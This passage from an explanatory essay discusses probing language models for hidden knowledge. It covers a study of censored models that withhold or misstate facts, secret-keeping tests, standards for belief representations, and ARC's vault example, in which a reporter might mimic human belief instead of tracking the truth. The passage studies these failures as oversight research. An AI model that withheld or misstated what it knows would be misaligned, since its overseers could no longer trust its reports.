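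In most of these experiments, researchers had to create the gap between the information a model contains and what it outputs. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) instead uses released models, including Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-0528, that withhold or misstate certain facts, and tests ways of getting honest answers from them. Using released models avoids the worry that the researchers' own training made the hidden information unusually easy to find.

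### When an internal signal counts as a belief

A probe that passes such tests may have found what the network believes, or something that happens to coincide with it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each of which a signal can meet to varying degrees. The table applies them to the rival that matters for the vault.

| Standard | What it requires | Would a signal for "what people believe" meet it? |
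| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The signal is mostly right on questions where the network should know the answer | Yes, where people are right |
| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases the statement | Yes, as far as people's beliefs are coherent |
| Uniformity | It works the same way across subjects | It could |
| Use | The network relies on it, as it would on a belief, in producing its output | Yes, in a human simulator |

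Herrmann and Levinstein say that accuracy and coherence aren't enough on their own. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, where "true" coincides with "true and believed by most Westerners" and with "true and easy to verify online". Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that one kind of probe scored over 80% on common facts but only 40% to 60% when the statements included negations. Adding negations to a test is easy, but removing everything else that coincides with truth is much harder.

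CCS's loss rewards coherence only between a statement and its negation, which is why the arbitrary rules also satisfy it. CCS did fairly well on uniformity, since a probe trained only on product reviews averaged 71.8% on other tasks. Poulis and colleagues' probes failed as tasks became harder, which counts against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement. If a network tracked the truth differently in each subject, it would have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them in a new subject.

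Whether the network uses the signal seems the most promising standard, because researchers can test it by changing the signal from "true" to "false" and seeing whether the network does worse at its task. Mallen and colleagues ran such interventions and found that one type of probe identified directions that influenced the output far more than those identified by other probes. An oracle is harder to assess because its answer doesn't show which part of the network produced it.

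In the vault example, the result of an intervention depends on which output the engineers watch. If they intervene on a human simulator and watch its answers, the answers will change with the signal for human belief but not with the signal for the diamond. They should instead watch the predictor's video, because changing the diamond signal should alter what it shows when somebody later takes down the photo, even if the reporter's answer stays the same. This test is close to ARC's requirement that tracking the diamond should help the predictor make good predictions.

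The four standards, like ARC's list of signs of knowledge, take the meanings of people's words for granted, so they don't answer Kripke's skeptic. Herrmann and Levinstein chose them partly because they are useful to people studying a model, and they leave open whether any language model meets the standards.

### Tests with known answers

As in the arithmetic studies, the researchers had an answer key. Mallen and colleagues explain that they couldn't use questions that human experts can't answer, because they would have had no way to measure progress. Their "hard" questions were hard only relative to the training questions.

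The answer key also influenced choices that look like part of the method. Burns and colleagues used correct answers to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "true". Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of the question for each of their secret-keeping tests and kept the one that did better on a separate set of examples with known answers. Mallen and colleagues' rule for choosing a layer needs labels only for easy questions, but their reason for adopting it was that they had already seen which layers followed the truth with Bob.

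A failed test is still informative, because a probe that follows Alice's opinion about a movie is a poor candidate for reporting whether a diamond is safe. A pass is harder to interpret, because the test covers only the distractions that somebody thought to include. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody knows the right answers, a method's failure "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically".

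Suppose the head of security has two probes attached to the vault's predictor. For tonight's scene, the middle-layer probe indicates that the diamond is gone, and the late-layer probe indicates that it is safe. Experiments on language models give her some reason to trust the middle-layer probe. But her predictor forecasts video, so the strength of that reason depends on whether it represents information the way language models do. She has no scenes with known answers that she could use to check this.
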